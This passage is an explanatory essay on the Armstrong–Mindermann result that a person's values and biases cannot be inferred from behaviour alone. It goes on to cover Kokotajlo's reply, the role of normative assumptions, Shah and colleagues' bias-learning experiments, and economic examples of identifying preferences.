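A planner here is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Suppose an observer knows what a woman would do in every possible situation, including that she would always call her friend instead of working on her manuscript. He can say that she is perfectly rational and her reward is highest for whatever she does. He can also say that she is perfectly anti-rational and her reward is lowest for whatever she does, or that she values nothing and just follows a rule of making the call. All three explanations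 fit her behaviour perfectly.

The true explanation is not necessarily simpler than the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A short additional program can take the simplest pair that fits her behaviour, run that planner on that reward, record the resulting policy, and use it to build any of the three explanations. Each of them is therefore longer than the simplest possible explanation by at most a fixed amount, however complicated she is. They also argue that the true account of a human being is probably more complicated than these three, because it has to describe her biases and her values separately.

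The result applies directly to unseen choice sets. She may never have thought of the manuscript, which is a fact about her planner, or she may not care about it, which is a fact about her reward. Even a complete record of her behaviour and a preference for simpler explanations don't determine which is true.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the argument may prove too much. A similar argument would seem to show that simplicity can't separate physical laws from initial conditions, yet physicists do separate them. This is a reason to doubt that the result rules out every useful notion of simplicity. But physicists can often test a law by setting up new initial conditions, and it is less clear what experiment would distinguish a perfectly rational person from a perfectly anti-rational one with the opposite values.

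Armstrong and Mindermann's own response is that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as evidence of a person's values, and that he can't derive these assumptions from her behaviour. For example, he might assume that when she says "I forgot about the manuscript" and sounds annoyed, she has made a mistake by her own standards. Most people make this modest assumption about each other every day. It also uses evidence other than her choices.

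In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer people's biases instead of having a researcher specify them. They trained neural networks to imitate simulated planners with biases such as short-sightedness. The learner needed either some tasks where it knew the reward or an initial assumption that the planner was close to optimal. Learning the planner sometimes led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

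Economists make similar assumptions when they have reason to trust them. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that treated winning the game as the server's known reward and inferred what players believed about where to aim their serves. They also cite a proof that watching experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and how much they discount the future. In both cases, the observer can learn about one part of the decision because something he knows or can vary determines the other.

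An observer may not always need to separate values from planning. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward that fits the data. If a shop raises the price of one jam and changes nothing else, an observer may be able to predict that jam's sales without knowing whether customers who didn't buy the other jams had noticed them. If the shop moves the jams to a different shelf, the prediction depends on whether those customers had noticed the other jams.
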